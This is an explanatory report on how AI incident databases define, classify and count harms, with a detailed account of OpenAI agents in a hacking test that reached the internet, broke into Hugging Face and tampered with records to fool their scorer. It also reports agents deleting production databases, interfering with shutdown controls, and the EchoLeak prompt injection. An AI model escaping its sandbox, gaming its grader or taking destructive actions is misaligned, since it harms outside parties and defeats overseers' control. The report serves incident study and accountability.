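# How AI incidents are named, classified and counted

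## Who records AI incidents and how an event becomes a statistic

An AI incident is a harmful event in which an artificial intelligence system plays a part, such as a driverless car killing a pedestrian or a false face-recognition match leading to an innocent person's arrest. Volunteers, universities, companies and governments keep lists of these events, and the lists are the main public record of the harm AI does. Several newer lists cover only AI agents, which are systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step human approval.

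Incident counts vary widely between lists. In 2026 the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database held 30 incidents going back to 2022, as Mawson reported in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (2026). The Agent Incident Registry, which covers the same years, held 487, and *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an index on a personal website that covers generative AI as well as agents, had more than 7,000 entries. Each total depends on where the compilers looked, what they included and when they treated two news stories as one event, and any of those choices can greatly raise or lower it.

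### The basic terms

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and every backup in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, recorded the event as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). According to the record, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the code editor Cursor, had misinterpreted a routine task.

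The program that deleted the data was an AI agent in the sense above because it ran the delete command itself, rather than writing it out for an engineer to run as a chatbot might. The deletion was an incident because a company actually lost data, though some definitions of "incident" also include near harm. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so, such as another firm giving the same agent the same power over its backups. If an engineer there cancelled the delete command just before it ran, that would be a near miss, an event that almost caused harm.

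A report is one article or submission about an event, and a record is the database entry that groups all the reports of that event. For example, Incident 1263 on the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page is a single record with 34 reports. It concerns a purported Chinese state-linked group that reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage. A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories with rules for assigning events to them. One taxonomy, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has seven domains. The espionage case would go in the domain for malicious actors, and the PocketOS case in the one for safety failures and limitations of AI systems.

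Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, and the base rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where both figures exist. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) takes 975 incidents in the United States in 2025 from mandatory filings with the road-safety regulator and estimates 156 million miles of driving, or about six incidents per million miles. For coding agents, exposure would have to be something like the number of sessions in which an agent had permission to delete live data, a figure the public trackers don't have.

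### Where the word "incident" came from

The AI Incident Database (AIID), the oldest of the databases in wide use, grew out of a spreadsheet in 2018. Its stated purpose is modelled on transport safety, where engineers can consult records from the US Federal Aviation Administration and FARS, the federal register of fatal road crashes, to avoid repeating past failures.

The founders then needed a name for the rows of the spreadsheet. Sean McGregor, the database's executive director, looked back at the candidates for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST. According to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" were unsuitable because they exclude intentional harm. A fraudster's deepfake video, for example, is not a malfunction, since the software did what its user wanted. "Vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" describe conditions, while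 the database was meant to record events that had happened. "Crash", "recall", "misuse" and "catastrophe" were too specific. That left "incident", which implies almost nothing about cause or blame.

That made the term "AI incident" easy to adopt but left it with little specific meaning. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the OECD still described it as an "emerging term" in 2024. By 2026 McGregor himself was asking people to qualify it, as in "AI security incident", "AI safety incident" or "AI misuse incident".

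The transport model also carried over to AI only in part. Aviation regulators know the size of the fleet and who operates each aircraft, and they combine mandatory reporting with incentives for voluntary reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that none of this exists for AI. McGregor notes that a company needs a catalogue of its own accidents to improve its products, but having one is a problem when it faces product-liability claims. Companies share information about security flaws more readily than information about accidents. Voluntary reports did not solve the counting problem in aviation either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) notes that NASA expressly disclaims any estimate of total frequency from its voluntary aviation safety reports.

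### The recorders

Most records of AI incidents begin as news articles. A reporter finds the victim, the court filing or the viral post, and incident databases collect the article. AI companies are the other original source, and often the only one for events inside their own systems. They describe incidents in blog posts, threat reports and system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. For example, Mawson reported that OpenAI had disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gathers such material in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The collection includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

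The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions in 2026, and the database's leaderboard credits 3,336 of them, more than half, to its lead editor, Daniel Atherton. The AIAAIC Repository, an independent initiative also curated by hand, has a broader scope, covering "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". On 17 June 2026 it held 2,249 records and AIID held 1,505, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study that drew on both.

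The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is automated. A news-tracking service, Event Registry, supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models label each cluster as an incident, a hazard or something else. The OECD warns readers on the site not to present the contents as its official views. The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels AIID's records with a language-model classifier that a company called Arcola AI built and operates. It adds no new events, so adding its total to AIID's counts the same events twice. MIT cautions that the underlying reports are voluntary and therefore a biased sample.

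Three trackers concentrate on agents or on AI systems acting against instructions. The security company Enkrypt AI publishes one of them, the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), and compares it in *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) to CVE, the public catalogue that gives every known software vulnerability a permanent number. Each AIR record needs a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation from it. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells products for securing agents. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is far smaller, and its cases include unauthorised deletions, financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls.

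The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, finds incidents in screenshots and chat links that users post on X, rather than in press reports. Its staff look for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the method in *Scheming in the wild*. Software collects the posts, each post is scored out of nine on a rubric, and those that score five or more count as incidents after duplicates are removed. The paper reports 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, but that label also covers behaviour that may only be a precursor to scheming.

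Of those who record AI incidents, only regulators can compel a report. The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", and laws in California and New York similarly require reports from a few frontier developers. Mengesha and colleagues observe that the EU authorities have no mandate to pool or publish the reports they receive, and that the two state laws do not require public disclosure.

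| Tracker | Run by | Source material | What it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Harm and near harm involving any AI system |
| AIAAIC | Independent initiative | Public sources and submissions | Incidents and controversies, including non-AI algorithms |
| AIM | OECD | News articles from Event Registry | Incidents and hazards |
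| MIT AI Incident Tracker | MIT, with Arcola AI | AIID's records | Whatever AIID admits |
| AIR | Enkrypt AI | 17 channels, including security advisories, press and court records | Agent events, including demonstrations without harm |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Screenshots and chat links on X | Scheming and related behaviour |

### Five filters between an event and a record

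Mengesha and colleagues describe five filters that an event must pass through before it appears in any tracker. Detection means that the harm occurs and somebody can notice it. Attribution means that somebody recognises it as a failure of AI. Recording means that a trace survives, disclosure means that the trace reaches a person who reports it, and capture means that a database adds the report.

A spectacular event passes all five easily. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) summarises one in which thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped containment, posted more than 18,000 messages on DseWiki, a German programming site, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That many messages on a public website were hard to miss, and they were themselves a record of the event. OpenAI acknowledged failures of transparency and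 the EU opened an investigation, so attribution did not depend on an outsider's guess. Two outside organisations had been harmed, so several parties had a reason to talk about it. Once newspapers ran the story, AIM's software could pick it up without a submission.

The opposite case, also from Mengesha and colleagues, is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. Each applicant sees one refusal, and the pattern is visible only to someone who can compare thousands of decisions, so the harm may not even be detected. An applicant who does suspect something will probably blame a thin credit history or the bank before blaming a model. The lender may have the data to prove the pattern but has little reason to look. No single claimant can afford a lawsuit, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces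 the system without anyone having named the problem. The databases have no record of the case, although far more people may have lost money than in the German one.

Because an event must pass all five filters to be recorded, moderate differences in pass rates compound into large differences in the number of records. Suppose two kinds of harm each occur 1,000 times. If 90 percent of the first kind pass each filter, the database ends up with 1,000 × 0.9⁵, or about 590 records. If 50 percent of the second kind pass each filter, it ends up with 1,000 × 0.5⁵, or about 31. A reader would conclude that the first harm is about nineteen times as common as the second, even though both are equally common.

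Nobody knows what share of events passes each stage, because events that left no trace can't be counted, but there is evidence of losses at several stages. At the detection stage, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of production incidents. A provider that relied on its monitors alone would have missed more than a third. At the disclosure and capture stages, Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that news-based databases favour stories with a human victim and a measurable loss, and so miss technical misbehaviour by agents that only annoys a programmer. Their 698 incidents support this, although their own method also misses events, because a user must notice the behaviour, think it worth a screenshot and post it on X.

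The habits of a few publishers can also shape a whole dataset. Kumar and colleagues removed 75 records from the main group of 336 they analyse by excluding a single security-research website. Databases can also record events late. AIID added 109 incident numbers between February and April 2026, but Atherton (2026) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that not all of those events took place in those months. A chart by date of entry would therefore partly reflect when editors added records.

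Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless argue that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That seems fair for deaths and data breaches, but a lower bound is little help in the postcode case, where it is zero.

Even if a newspaper reported that case, not every tracker would include it. Besides passing the five filters, an event must fall within the database's scope. AIR excludes non-generative systems that decide who is eligible for something, which rules out most credit models, while AIID's broader definition would include the case.

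## Deciding whether an event counts as an incident

Most incident databases set their scope with a short definition, and small differences in wording determine which events they include. For example, a copyright lawsuit over the books a company used to train a chatbot could qualify under the definition in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which covers harm from the "development" of an AI system and counts breaches of intellectual property law as harm. AIID would probably exclude the lawsuit, because its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to leave out stories in which AI is only the destination of the data.

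### The wording of three definitions

The table compares the definitions that AIID, the OECD and AIAAIC use. AIAAIC's wording is as Sidhu and colleagues quote it.

| | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment | Actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | The event "causes or potentially causes harm" |
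| Part played by AI | An AI system "is implicated" | Development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm | AI, an algorithm or automation is involved |
| Kind of event | A specific event or traceable episode | An "event, circumstance or series of events" | A "sudden" event that "becomes public" |
| Danger without harm | Near harm is an incident, other danger an "issue" | A "hazard" | No separate category in the definition |

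The word "alleged" lets AIID record unproven claims. Its editors need at least one source that supports the essential event, and they put "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the title when the facts are disputed. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the record. The OECD's definition doesn't include "alleged", so it requires the harm to have happened. In practice, the OECD does not verify the news articles that AIM collects, so AIM records allegations too.

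To decide whether an AI system is "implicated", editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause. A court filing with citations invented by a chatbot passes the test even though a lawyer signed it, but a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme fails if the fault lay in ordinary access controls. The OECD's "directly or indirectly" is at least as broad, and its methodology sets no limit on how long an indirect chain may be. Neither definition requires the AI to malfunction, so a scam that uses a deepfake can count under both.

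AIAAIC's definition requires that an event "becomes public", which excludes events known only inside a company. AIID also excludes such events, because it records only publicly documented allegations. The OECD's definition doesn't require an event to be public, but its monitor, AIM, draws only on news reports. An accident known only inside a company can therefore meet the OECD's definition and never appear in AIM.

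The word "sudden" seems to exclude harm that builds up slowly, but such harm could still enter AIAAIC's repository, which also collects controversies. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC invites cases in which a system's opacity contributed to a backlash.

### Near misses

AIID counts a near miss as an incident only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, and this event counts as near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard contained it. Under the OECD's definitions, the first event is a hazard, in the same category as dangers that never came close to hurting anyone.

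The main argument for recording near misses is that they reveal a failure before it harms anyone. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries formally monitor near misses to detect problems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Waiting for confirmed harm can also take too long. If thieves steal a developer's model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the developer may never see what the thieves do with them.

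The argument against counting near misses is that identifying one requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Annotators for an early taxonomy on the AI Incident Database marked 41 incidents as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. A database that records only realised harm avoids some of these judgements, but the 44 unclear cases suggest that realised harm is often hard to establish too.

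AIID's rule about outside intervention works for robots but is hard to apply to AI agents, many of which ask the user to approve risky commands. If an agent asks to delete a live database and the user refuses, the approval prompt has worked as a built-in safeguard, but the person who refused is outside the system. An editor could argue either that this counts as an incident or that it doesn't. The rule also excludes most cases in which safeguards succeed. Kumar and colleagues observe that such successes are seldom reported anyway, so incident records are a poor guide to which safeguards work.

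### Demonstrations and tests

Kumar and colleagues open their account of AIR with two events from the summer of 2025. In July, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database, the kind a working service depends on. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and despite repeated instructions to make no changes. While working on a coding task the user had given it, the agent issued several consequential commands without seeking approval for each. AIR records the event as realised harm because data was actually lost.

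The other event, from June, is a demonstration. Researchers showed that an attack called EchoLeak could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email, leak data. The attacker sends the victim a specially written email, which the victim never has to click on. When the victim later uses Copilot, it retrieves the email automatically, and the attacker's text causes it to send data out. The title of a paper on the attack calls it a "real-world" exploit, but AIR codes it as demonstrated only, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

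AIR includes both the Replit deletion and the Copilot attack, and uses a separate field to record whether a real party suffered a consequence. AIID would treat the deletion as an incident and the attack as an issue, its category for dangers that have not yet led to a qualifying event. The attack would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. AIAAIC might count it as an incident because its wording includes "potentially causes harm".

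Atherton and McGregor count an attempted attack on a real target as near harm if harm was credible and an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance prevented it. A failed attack on a customer can therefore be an incident even though a successful demonstration on a researcher's own account is not. This makes sense in a record of danger to real people and companies, although it would seem backwards if the aim were to find weaknesses.

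There are good reasons to record demonstrations somewhere, because the vendor can fix the flaw before criminals use it and people who design safety tests need to know how the attack works. But the number of demonstrations depends heavily on how many researchers are looking, so adding them to the harm count would make a product look more harmful because more people had studied it. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends distinguishing realised harm from potential harm, so that researchers can track the first and still study the second. AIR does this with a separate field, but "no documented harm" doesn't mean that no harm occurred, since the victim of a data leak may never find out about it.

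AIID normally excludes benchmark failures and errors that stay inside testing or private drafting. For example, an invented citation in a lawyer's draft is a product error, and it becomes an incident if the lawyer files it with a court. One argument for including tests is that they may reveal dangerous behaviour before any customer encounters it. However, testers often construct a situation to provoke the behaviour and can run it thousands of times, so a failure in a test is hard to compare with one in daily use.

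Some tests cause harm outside the test. In one AIR record, a research demonstration ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. Kumar and colleagues code this as realised harm, which seems clearly right. They do the same for a research project that found 11,908 working credentials, after which the affected vendors replaced or revoked the keys. This case is less clear, because the consequence they cite is mostly cleanup work. In both cases they consider whether a consequence reached a real party, which is a better criterion than whether the event began as a test. AIID's exclusion of tests is also only a presumption, and editors may admit a test that led to a concrete harmful event.

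### Harm without a clear date

A database entry normally needs a date, but some of the most serious harms don't have one. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to show how an incident can lack a clear beginning and end. It is unclear when the problematic components entered the decision process, and the harm to the families continued after the accusations stopped. AIID has a single record for the scandal, Incident 101, although each family could be seen as the victim of a separate event.

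Requiring a specific event lets editors check a date, a place and a victim against the sources, and gives them grounds to reject general criticism of a product. It also biases selection towards crashes and deletions and against systems that do a little damage to many people over years. The OECD's definition can include such systems because it uses the word "circumstance", while AIAAIC's word "sudden" excludes them.

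Under AIID's 2026 guide, a continuing harm is an incident if editors can identify a bounded deployment and trace actual decisions. If a source shows only a statistical disparity, editors file it as an issue until they can find the underlying events. In the earlier example of the lender whose model penalises certain postcodes, editors would record an incident based on a news report that traced refusals to the model, but not based on a study that showed only that refusal rates differed by postcode.

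The editors apparently applied a looser standard in 2024. Paeth and colleagues discuss Incident 348, in which YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more election-fraud content to the viewers who were most sceptical of the election's legitimacy. They could not say whether any individual viewer had been harmed, but they thought polarising political discourse might harm society as a whole, and they wrote that AIID included such cases. An editor applying the 2026 guide strictly might file the same report as an issue.

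### Nearly 700 cases in one entry

Automated databases have to make these decisions without an editor, and they can get them wrong. The OECD's AIM, for example, logged a news story about the Loss of Control Observatory's study of nearly 700 cases as a single AI incident. The entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, is dated 27 March 2026.

The OECD describes the procedure that produces these entries:

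1. AIM treats each cluster of articles from Event Registry as one event.
2. A small language model discards clusters that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events, working from a summary.
3. The models label each article in the cluster from its text, and the most common label wins.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles.
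5. The system finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The OECD describes no step in which a model must identify how many events an article covers, or whether it covers an event or a study of events. The articles reported that AI systems had deleted people's emails and files, so the models detected harm and classified it as an incident. The first step produced the total of one because all the outlets were covering the same study. A more capable model with the same instructions would probably make the same mistake. A simple remedy would be to add a question about whether the article describes one event, several events or a study.

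The voting in the third step also makes the label depend on how journalists wrote the story. The models labelled 14 of the entry's 15 articles as incidents and one, from the website The Cool Down, as a hazard, on the grounds that "no direct harm has been reported". If eight of the 15 outlets had written about the study in that way, AIM would have classed it as a hazard, even if the underlying cases were the same. Voting can correct a single odd reading but is less useful when outlets copy one another. Seven of the articles are in Greek, and two of those have the same headline.

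The machine-written explanation for the entry also wrongly concludes that the event meets the criteria for harm to critical infrastructure. It cites "risks to critical infrastructure", which are hazards under the OECD's own definitions. The deleted emails and files are a better reason to call the cases incidents, assuming that the users' accounts were accurate.

An AIID editor would probably have filed the study as an issue and considered creating separate records for any cases with an identifiable victim and loss. But human editors could not easily match the volume of AIM, whose software analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day.

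### What remains unsettled

The AI Incident Database (AIID) developed its detailed rules from disputed cases. It has long told the public to submit an event when in doubt, so that candidate cases would help settle the criteria. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that two years after the database's public launch, many submissions that didn't meet the definition had piled up in the review queue. The paper introduced the "issue" category for these submissions. In 2024 the editors planned to align the category with the OECD's "hazard", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

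More detailed rules would not help with some events. Deciding whether AI is implicated requires working out what would have happened without it, and Paeth and colleagues accept that this is sometimes impossible. A company may have kept too few logs, or somebody may have destroyed them, and a legal duty to report would not recover the missing records. Similarly, annotators often cannot know whether intangible harm definitely occurred or only could have. Better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed.

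The editors recommend recording the uncertainty. One taxonomy on AIID marks each technical cause of a failure as "known" or "potential", and later editors can revise the label when more evidence appears. This works well for details within a record but helps less in deciding whether to create the record, because each event must be either counted or left out.

Two years later, in July 2026, a survey by Sidhu and colleagues found that the main definitions still disagreed about whether an event must have caused harm to count as an incident. The OECD and the EU AI Act require that harm has occurred, while AIID and AIAAIC also include some events in which it has not. The survey lists several open questions, including how to separate a near miss from a realised incident, and when a single incident starts and stops. Sidhu and colleagues also found no settled way to check whether a new definition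 is useful. They worry less about competing taxonomies, which can describe different aspects of the same event, than about competing definitions, which determine companies' legal obligations. AIID's October guide answers the question about near misses with its rule about outside intervention, but only AIID's own editors have to follow that rule.

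## Choosing the words: "rogue", "escaped", "misaligned" or "security incident"

A journalist or a company usually names an incident before any database editor has looked at it. They have to choose the name on the day the incident becomes public, often before anyone knows the cause. An automated database such as the OECD's AIM then generates its title from the news coverage. The names for a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 changed several times in six weeks as more facts came out.

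### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises. In each, an AI agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a research prototype that the company never meant to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a smaller part.

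In May, two months before the break-in, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant only for installing software. By 26 May, some had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at the time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. The internal service failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI removed the access they had gained and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

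On 8 July agents got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to an outside investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Forlini (2026) summarised the investigation for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

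Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring software flagged it. The company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI's network started a separate investigation. The companies' findings matched a day later, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the same break-in.

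OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, saying that its models had been trying to cheat on the test and had looked for the solutions on Hugging Face. On 26 August it published its technical report, which disclosed the warning signs from May and June. METR and Redwood published theirs the same day. The outside investigators corrected the account of the motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers when they attacked Hugging Face. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate.

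### From an unknown attacker to "misaligned" models

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an "autonomous AI agent system" and repeatedly referred to "the attacker". The company's logs, with more than 17,000 events, were good evidence that software had run the campaign, but they did not show that a hostile outsider had launched it. The company said it did not know which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model with its restrictions defeated or an openly downloadable one without any, but both guesses were wrong.

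As more was disclosed about the Hugging Face breach, headlines at Axios, a news site, shifted responsibility from an unidentified AI agent to OpenAI's model and then to OpenAI itself. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared on 20 July, when the attacker was still unknown, and also discussed criminals and nation-state hackers. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* followed a day later. The headline on 26 August, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), was about the company's own conduct.

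OpenAI (2026) used the term "security incident" in its first announcement. The term is accurate, since the agents had entered another company's systems without permission, but it leaves cause, intent and responsibility open. The announcement's title presented OpenAI as Hugging Face's partner in addressing the incident, and readers had to open the post to learn that OpenAI's own models had caused it. The neutral term may be enough for people who defend computer networks. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the practical lessons, such as isolating whatever runs code and monitoring credentials, predate the incident.

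By August, OpenAI was describing the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Unlike "security incident", "misaligned" is a claim about the cause. It means that the models behaved in a way their developer had not intended, which does not require malice. OpenAI had mentioned alignment in July too, but by August it had evidence from training. Its reviewers found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased over the training runs that produced the prototype, and that training had sometimes rewarded both behaviors.

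"Misaligned" is therefore well supported, as long as it isn't taken to mean that only the model was at fault. OpenAI trained the model, reduced the safeguards and let an ExploitGym run continue after the June alert. It also gave the agents tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In later experiments, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100 when OpenAI ran the same model with the software and standing instructions of its public ChatGPT product.

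### What the press called it

The table sets out what a reader could reasonably take from each name.

| Name | Cause | Intent | Who is responsible | Fact that best supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous AI agent system" | An automated attack | Hostile, given "the attacker" | An unknown outsider | Thousands of logged actions |
| "Security incident" | Left open | Left open | Left open | Access without permission |
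| "Misaligned" | Behaviour the developer did not intend | None needed | The developer, through training | Training had rewarded similar cheating |
| "Rogue" | The model's own choices | Disobedience or rebellion | The model | No person chose Hugging Face as a target |
| "Escaped" | A breach of containment | A purpose of getting out | The model, or whoever built the sandbox | Agents reached the internet |
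| "Ran amok" | A breakdown of restraint | None, or blind aggression | The model | Some agents drifted from their tasks |
| "Lost control" | Failed supervision | None needed | The company | OpenAI took a week to notice |

The dispute over "rogue" started at once. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, an article for Scientific American, Stokel-Walker (2026) noted that the word suggests an agent rebelled or became malicious. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in the same article: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thought the agent had simply cheated. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge similarly told Fortune that the models had followed the goal they were given in an unexpected way.

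Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was accurate if it meant that the model had behaved far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than that it had malicious goals of its own. He also disputed the idea that the agent had only done as it was told, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

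Woodward is right that the agents did not start with a private aim unrelated to the test, but "it did what it was asked" goes too far. The exercises were meant to measure whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, and breaking into Hugging Face did not do that. In their recorded reasoning, some agents even described the attack as arguably unauthorised. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot check exactly what the prompt asked for or prohibited.

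The word "cheated" has proved more accurate than "rogue". In July the agents appeared to have stolen an answer key. The August reports describe a more elaborate deception, in which agents tampered with records of their own actions to fool the scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers. It also found that the tampering was pointless, because its version of the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

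The computer scientist Cal Newport went further than Woodward and argued that there was no rogue agent, because ExploitGym systems are built to get around restrictions and break into servers. In his view, the real problem was OpenAI's carelessness. That charge is easier to defend now than it was in July, because OpenAI has since disclosed warnings. But a system built to attack assigned targets won't necessarily attack an unassigned one, and nobody at OpenAI had picked Hugging Face.

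"Escaped" is a narrower claim, and the evidence for it is strong if it refers only to the network restrictions. Axios wrote that the models "escaped their sandbox". However, the word can also suggest that the models had moved beyond OpenAI's reach, which they had not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI could still identify the model and control access to it. "Escaped" also makes the sandbox sound more secure than it was. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Time magazine that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed.

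Khlaaf's comment appears in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), which is unusual among the early headlines in making the company the subject of the verb. The facts support "lost control" for 8 to 19 July, when agents were attacking systems and the people in charge did not know it, but not the stronger claim that OpenAI could no longer stop the models. The company began shutting down the test runs on the day of the alert and later locked away the files containing the prototype.

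"Ran amok" is the least accurate description. The agents divided up the work, shared discoveries and pursued a fairly specific aim over several days. OpenAI did find that some agents had drifted from their own exercises into gathering access for the group, and that some got in one another's way, but this looks more like poor organization than frenzy.

A name can pass from the press into a database, as it did in AIM's entry. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) repeats the press's "escape" in its title, and the machine-written explanation below it attributes the attack to the system's "malfunction". "Malfunction" is a doubtful description of models that were using hacking skills in a hacking test. The word was also unnecessary, since the OECD's definition also covers harm from the development or use of an AI system.

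### When the headline and the article disagree

Several outlets attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), in Scientific American, reported that the company had said in a blog post that its agent went rogue, and added that the agent "ran amok". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, also attributed the word to OpenAI, although it quoted a statement in which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the event a "significant security incident". A BBC article republished by Hiru News opened by reporting that OpenAI had "revealed" that its models went rogue after it lost control of them. OpenAI's post of 21 July contains none of these expressions. Readers could easily have thought the company had admitted to something more dramatic than it had.

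Other headlines did not match the articles below them. Nolan's headline in Fortune described the models as going rogue, but the text explained that they "were also not pursuing a goal of their own choosing". Scientific American published Cameron's article and Woodward's objection on the same day, but the web title of the piece containing the objection still called the system "OpenAI's rogue agent". More than a month later, Forlini's careful account of the outside investigation ran under a headline about a "rogue AI attack".

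The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) covers the disagreement in its text, though not in its headline. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that talk of an AI acting on its own deflected some of the blame from the company, because people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the agent had carried out the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Both statements can be true, because the agents chose the target during a test whose conditions people at OpenAI had chosen. A headline that mentions only one of these facts will seem to settle who was to blame.

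The pattern continued with the German wiki incident, which OpenAI's agents also caused. TechRadar used "hijacking" in its headline, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026), and reported just below it that OpenAI called the incident a "misalignment".

### Does human-like language change readers' minds?

Critics of words such as "rogue" worry that describing software as if it were a person leads readers to misjudge what it can do and whom to blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this literature, warns that such descriptions may conceal the people and institutions that build and deploy AI systems. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites content analyses by Ryazanov, Shardlow, Inie and others, published between 2024 and 2026, which found that such language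 recurs in AI research, media coverage and public descriptions of AI.

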